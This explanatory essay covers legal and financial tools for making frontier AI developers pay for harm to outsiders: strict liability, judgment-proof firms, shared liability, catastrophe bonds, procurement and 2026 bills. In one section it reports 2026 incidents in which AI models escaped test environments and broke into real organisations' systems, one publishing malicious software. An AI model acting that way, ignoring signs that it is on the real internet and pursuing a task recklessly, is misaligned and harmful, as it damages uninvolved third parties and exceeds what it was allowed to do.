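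The corporate structure also never stayed fixed long enough to study. OpenAI loosened its rules when it needed capital, so its funding and structure influenced each other. Anthropic's founders chose its structure, hired its staff and set its policies, so nobody can separate the effect of its trust from the effect of the founders themselves.

A single hard case could still make one of the two readings more likely. The drift thesis would be much weaker if Anthropic kept a model off the market for six months and lost clients because a rival was selling an equally capable one. If Anthropic's board and Trust instead approved a dangerous release on the grounds that others were doing the same, that would weaken Amodei's account. Neither was publicly known to have happened by early December 2026.

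## Liability, insurance and procurement as ways to make someone pay

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that customers will pay much to protect strangers. The law can make someone else pay, as a tax or a lawsuit could make the factory on the river pay for its waste. In Shavell's accident example, a firm that had to compensate people who were not its customers for every accident would spend 3 on precautions to save 5 in expected damages.

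American courts mostly apply a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* for applying strict liability to advanced AI, as courts do to blasting with dynamite, which stays dangerous even when everyone is careful. Judges and juries would then not have to decide what counts as careful AI development. Porcaro would make the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. He admits that courts have traditionally kept this doctrine for physical injury and property damage, and might not extend it to stolen data.

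### A $5 trillion harm and an $800 billion company

Suppose that a developer worth $800 billion considers the $2 billion safety programme, which cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This time the catastrophe would cost outsiders $5 trillion, so the programme is worth $5 billion a year to them. The developer compares the cost with what it expects to save in damages:

| Legal rule | Developer's expected saving per year | Does it run the programme? |
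|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | No |
| Strict liability, if it could pay in full | $5 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability, with $800 billion to lose | $0.8 billion | No |

A company's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so a developer worth $800 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $5 trillion harm than an $800 billion one. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it causes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that no single AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. For scale, it cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

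Strict liability would still get the developer to pay for any programme that cost less than $800 million, much more than customers seem likely to fund. But that figure probably overstates the effect of liability, because a catastrophe might ruin the developer even without a lawsuit, as governments shut it down and customers left. If it expected to lose $500 billion that way, lawsuits could take only the remaining $300 billion.

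Victims could collect at most 16 cents per dollar of harm, and in practice much less, since most of the developer's value rests on expected future profits. Limited assets also remove the developer's financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller, because halving the harm to $2.5 trillion would save it nothing.

A company can also try to limit what it would have to pay by putting risky work in a separate corporation with few assets. A reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional notes that oil tanker companies often create a corporation for each ship, so that after a spill no one has enough money to be worth suing. An AI developer could try something similar with its riskiest work, although a court might hold the parent company liable anyway.

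### Harm to outsiders during tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, and later found a fourth.

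All four incidents happened during security tests in which the model had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one case, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran within about an hour.

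In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), saying the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also said the models had never tried to hide what they did.

The organisations the models broke into had not agreed to be part of any test, and they bore at least some of the cost. Anthropic said in July that it was working to repair the damage with the two it had been able to reach, and did not mention compensation. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so without Anthropic's disclosure they might never have known they had anyone to sue. Hugging Face had to contain its own breach, using an AI model to review more than 17,000 actions, according to TechSpot's *Hugging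 Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what its models had done, and for $100 million of computing power for researchers to build defences.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI, accusing it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). That accusation is close to how economists define the problem. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

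The group wants an injunction, a court order to stop certain practices. An injunction avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a court can forbid a dangerous practice however little the company owns. But the judge has to work out, before a catastrophe happens, which practices to forbid.

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily have paid for damage on this scale, so the obstacle was the law, not their assets. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that nobody might be held responsible under today's law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) adds that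 few precedents show how careful a developer must be.

The tests also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models. A customer who chose Claude for those safeguards would not have helped protect the companies Claude attacked, because the harm came from the developer's internal work, which no customer had bought.

### Charging for near misses

A company can't pay more in damages than its assets are worth. A court could get around this limit by charging the company extra for small accidents, while it can still pay. Weil has argued for doing this with punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost.

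Suppose the kind of carelessness that might cause the $5 trillion catastrophe would also cause about a thousand lesser accidents for each catastrophe. The developer could pay $800 billion towards the catastrophe, leaving $4.2 trillion unpaid. If courts added a thousandth of the unpaid amount, $4.2 billion, to the damages for each lesser accident, the developer would expect to pay for all the risk it created. A programme that cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would also prevent about one lesser accident a year. The developer would then save about $4.2 billion a year in added damages, on top of the original $0.8 billion, so it would run the programme.

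This calculation assumes a thousand lesser accidents for every catastrophe. If there were only a hundred, the right charge would be $42 billion, and courts have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the ratio. American courts would also be reluctant to award so much. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed about nine times the compensation, which would allow about $90 million for an accident that did $10 million of damage.

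Charges on this scale could also discourage companies from looking for accidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching records that no outsider could see. If each incident had cost it billions, it would have had a strong reason not to search. So the penalty for concealing an accident would have to be larger than the penalty for having one. On 9 October the federal government's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers that it would not tolerate delayed notification, Eastland reports, but did not say what the consequences would be.

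### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that if a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Riskier companies would owe a larger share, under a formula that might use their computing power, model size and AI revenue. American nuclear law already works a little like this. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of other large reactors must contribute, up to a fixed amount each.

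Suppose the $800 billion developer has four rivals worth $3.2 trillion together. The five companies could in principle pay $4 trillion of the $5 trillion harm, and the safety programme would save them $4 billion a year, twice its cost. But the developer that runs the programme would still save only $0.8 billion, while its rivals would save $3.2 billion, so the rivals would have to contribute to the programme or put pressure on the developer.

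Friedman expects AI developers to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits and share tools that make models safer. Because agreements between competitors could break antitrust law, he suggests that the statute could include an exemption.

Rival developers have some reason to police one another even without such a law, because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argued, one developer's accident could hurt them all. Events in 2026 partly fit this argument. OpenAI's breach led Anthropic to examine its own tests, and within months members of Congress were proposing bills that would cover every developer. But a small scandal can help a rival, as the boycott of ChatGPT helped Claude. Developers' shared interest in preventing accidents is strongest for those so bad that customers would leave all of them.

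An obvious objection to Friedman's scheme is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else pays part of the cost. His main answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. He would allow exceptions, perhaps with the rivals' money as a loan, because bankruptcy might pass a developer's staff and models to a less careful owner. He also argues that moral hazard already exists, because a judgment-proof company leaves the public to bear the damages it cannot pay. Under his scheme, rivals would bear them instead, and they are better placed to complain.

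Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would do little if courts rarely found the first company liable. It would also be hard to collect from a developer in China, so an American law could leave some competitors outside the scheme.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

A government could require every frontier developer to carry insurance against harm to outsiders. The insurer would inspect the developer and charge it more if its practices looked dangerous. A company that gives little weight to an unlikely disaster would still have to pay this year's premium, so a distant risk would affect its current budget.

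AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains why ordinary insurers can't yet do this for the worst cases. They set prices from records of past losses, which don't exist for AI catastrophes, and one catastrophe could exceed the capital of any insurer. The article proposes catastrophe bonds instead, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. The money would move in this order:

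1. Investors buy the bond, and a separate legal entity holds their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays them a yearly fee, higher than they could earn on a safe investment.
3. If a defined disaster happens, the entity releases the money for payouts and the investors lose some or all of it.
4. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

The fee would depend partly on an independent index of the developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Investors would need a lot of information before buying, so developers would have to publish risk measures and accept audits.

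Choosing what should trigger a payout is difficult. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payouts, but someone would have to specify in advance which events indicate a catastrophe. Using total losses across the industry would avoid disputes over blame but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

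The bonds would be small at first. In an example from an AI Frontiers article, five developers each pay $10 million a year and investors want a fee of 10% to 14%. That would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.01% of a $5 trillion harm. The hope in the article is that cover would reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Insurance premiums would therefore give developers only a weak incentive to be safer. A developer with $100 million of cover would pay $4 million more a year if its premium rate were 14% instead of 10%, which would not influence a company with $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue.

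Larger bonds could give the developer enough incentive to run the $2 billion programme. At the low end of AI Frontiers' estimates, the fee is five times the yearly loss that investors expect, so cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would cut the fee by 0.5% of the cover. Strict liability already gives the developer an incentive worth $0.8 billion. The saving on the fee would provide the remaining $1.2 billion if the cover were $240 billion and investors noticed the change in risk. But that is several times the size of the entire catastrophe bond market, which is worth tens of billions of dollars.

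AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might stay away only because they were unfamiliar with the product, or because they already owned a lot of AI shares, which would fall in the same disaster.

### Making the developer's clients liable

Liability could also fall on the businesses that use a model. In the earlier break-in example, a company refused a $250,000 safeguard because its own expected loss was only $100,000. If the law made it compensate the outsiders too, its expected loss would be $400,000 and it would buy the safeguard.

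If client companies were liable for the harm a model does to outsiders, they would pay to avoid it. They still could not easily tell whether a model was safe, so contract failure would return, and a seller they trusted would have an advantage. A nonprofit board might provide that trust, though an independent inspector might do it better. Liability for clients is therefore one of the few changes that could make a developer's legal form affect its sales.

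The Barnes & Thornburg alert *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would do a little to make companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause. It would let people sue developers for defective designs or a failure to warn. Businesses that deploy a model could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without permission, but they could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The developer would then pay the damages and could recover the cost through its prices.

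The judgment-proof problem is worse for many clients than for the developer. A small clinic with $5 million, for example, can't pay $30 million to strangers. Some of the worst dangers don't involve a business client. A terrorist might misuse a model through a personal account, a thief might steal it, or the model might cause harm during the developer's own tests, as in the 2026 incidents.

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks that AI safety advocates worry too much about harm to third parties and underrate contracts as a way to deal with it. Suppose a delivery firm leases vans driven by AI. It can insist that the developer reimburse it whenever a van hits a pedestrian, and the pedestrian gets paid without having signed a contract.

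One reader answers that the terms people accept in a contract depend on who would be liable without one. In the van example, the delivery firm asks for the promise because the pedestrian can already sue the firm. Another points out that contracts can't help when the user could not have foreseen the harm, or caused it deliberately and has no money, because the victim has no agreement with the developer.

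Ball concedes that contracts do not address catastrophic harm. He doubts that lawsuits would do much better, citing research that questions whether liability makes companies take more precautions. He also fears that lawyers would stretch a law about catastrophes to cover ordinary business. The first reader partly shares his doubt about catastrophes but considers liability one of the better tools for making companies careful.

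Ball and the reader disagree more sharply over industry standards. Ball would protect a company from liability if it followed them. Current law lets a company offer its compliance as evidence of care, but a jury may reject that evidence. The reader prefers current law because developers with a financial interest in lenient standards would help write them. Ball also suggests having government help write the standards, which both of them think would be better.

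### Governments that attach conditions to purchases

A government can make someone pay for safety without changing liability law, by buying only from developers that meet certain conditions. It might require outside audits, sealed test environments and insurance. Every bidder would face the same conditions, so a careful developer would not lose the contract to a careless one. The conditions would also protect people who never use the product, because a developer can't easily run a safety programme for only one client.

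In the earlier example, Americans gained about $425 million a year from the $2 billion programme, so the United States could sensibly pay up to that much above the market price for a model from a developer that ran the programme. A few large states could together cover the whole cost, but they would need an agreement because each would prefer the others to pay.

A single agency has much less influence, and Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract. A government gains influence by extending its conditions to its contractors, but it can use that influence for or against safety, and the Pentagon used it against Anthropic. Procurement protects outsiders only if the officials buying want to protect them and someone checks that the seller has kept its word.

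### Laws and proposals at the end of 2026

Most new American laws on frontier AI address gaps in information. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws should help victims and regulators find out what happened after an accident, but reporting an accident costs much less than paying for the harm it caused.

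The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. Several members of Congress think that existing law is not enough, and have proposed changes:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability law | Makes some companies pay for harm, with few precedents on AI agents | In force |
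| California's law on AI defences | Stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own | Signed in 2025 |
| State laws on frontier AI | Require disclosure and incident reports | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois |
| AI LEAD Act | Would let victims bring federal product liability claims over AI | Bill introduced in 2025 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking | Bill introduced in 2026 |
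| CLAIM Act | Would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| Shared liability and AI catastrophe bonds | Would spread the cost among rivals or investors | Proposals |

The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan drafted, comes closest to strict liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, so it is aimed at people who have no contract with them. The Hawley–Murphy bill is narrower and concerns hacking. Stanciuc says it would apply to developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill includes criminal as well as civil liability, which could matter to executives whose company could not pay the damages.

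The European Union has gone further than Washington on product liability. A directive it adopted in 2024 extends liability without fault to software, and was due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a developer could still pay no more than it had.

Congress could also remove some of the state rules. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published a draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists transparency, audits and federal pre-emption (overriding state law) among the draft's main provisions.
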